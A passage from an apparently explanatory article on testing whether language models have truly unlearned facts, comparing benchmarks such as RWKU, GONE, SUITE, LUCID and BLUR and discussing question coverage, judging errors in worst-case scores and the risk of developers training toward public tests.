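| Jin and colleagues, RWKU | Wikipedia pages | ordinary, fill-in-the-blank, nine other forms | yes, for one model | all questions | entities linked from the person's page | average ROUGE |
| Shah and colleagues | the model's own answers | direct, composed, aliases | yes, for each model | no rule | facts one or two steps away, common relations | average accuracy |
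| Dahal and colleagues, GONE | Wikidata, ConceptNet | direct, paraphrased, reverse, composed | yes, for each model | all but direct questions | same subject, object more than three steps away | average ROUGE and its change |
| Peleg and colleagues, SUITE | another model's list, checked by hand | direct, reverse, indirect | no | indirect questions | 16 tiers and three control groups | worst case |
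| Jiang and colleagues, LUCID | forget-set text | about four per triple | no | all questions | not tested | number of memorised answers |
| Hu and colleagues, BLUR | four existing benchmarks | forgotten and retained questions in one prompt | no | combined prompts | the retained half of each prompt | ROUGE against the original model's answers |

### What a question set can miss

No question set can include every route to a fact. If each entity has ten relations, a thousand three-step chains start from each entity, not counting reworded questions and aliases. Shah and colleagues deal with this by taking a random sample. LUCID covers every triple it extracts, but not every way to reach those facts. Even a set with every chain could miss a deduction from two separate answers, such as the names of Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

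The facts that most need testing may be the hardest to find. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best for well-known subjects. On specialised topics such as new protein compounds, models often answer inconsistently, and a fact that never comes up in the model's answers never enters the graph. They call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because testing for hidden knowledge requires drawing it out first. RWKU chose its people for their popularity, but many deletion requests will presumably come from people who are not well known. For a private person, the only workable source of facts may be documents they supply themselves.

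Judging errors affect a worst-case score more than an average. If a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless answers as revealing the fact, an average rises by about one percentage point. Under a worst-case rule with 45 questions per fact, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{45}$, or 36 per cent, if the errors are independent. SUITE's judge seems to do better, since several models scored 0 on the Challenger topic. But the best of them, JensUn++, replies with clear refusals, which are easier to judge than vague or garbled answers.

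Once a test is public, developers can also train for it. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called RULE, which repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds those that reveal the fact to the forget set. Its leak@128 on TOFU is 0.041, compared with 0.622 for the retrained model. RULE uses the same kind of sampling and scoring as the test to find leaks, so this figure doesn't show how the model would handle a reverse or composed question. Under the retraining standard, a score so far below the retrained model's is also a sign that something is wrong.

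Holding back one form of question, as SUITE does, gives some protection until developers begin to train on that form too. Shah and colleagues would prefer tests that generate new questions each time. Their graph-building process already produces a somewhat different graph on every run. This makes the test harder to prepare for, but it also means that two groups who build their own graphs will score their methods on different questions.
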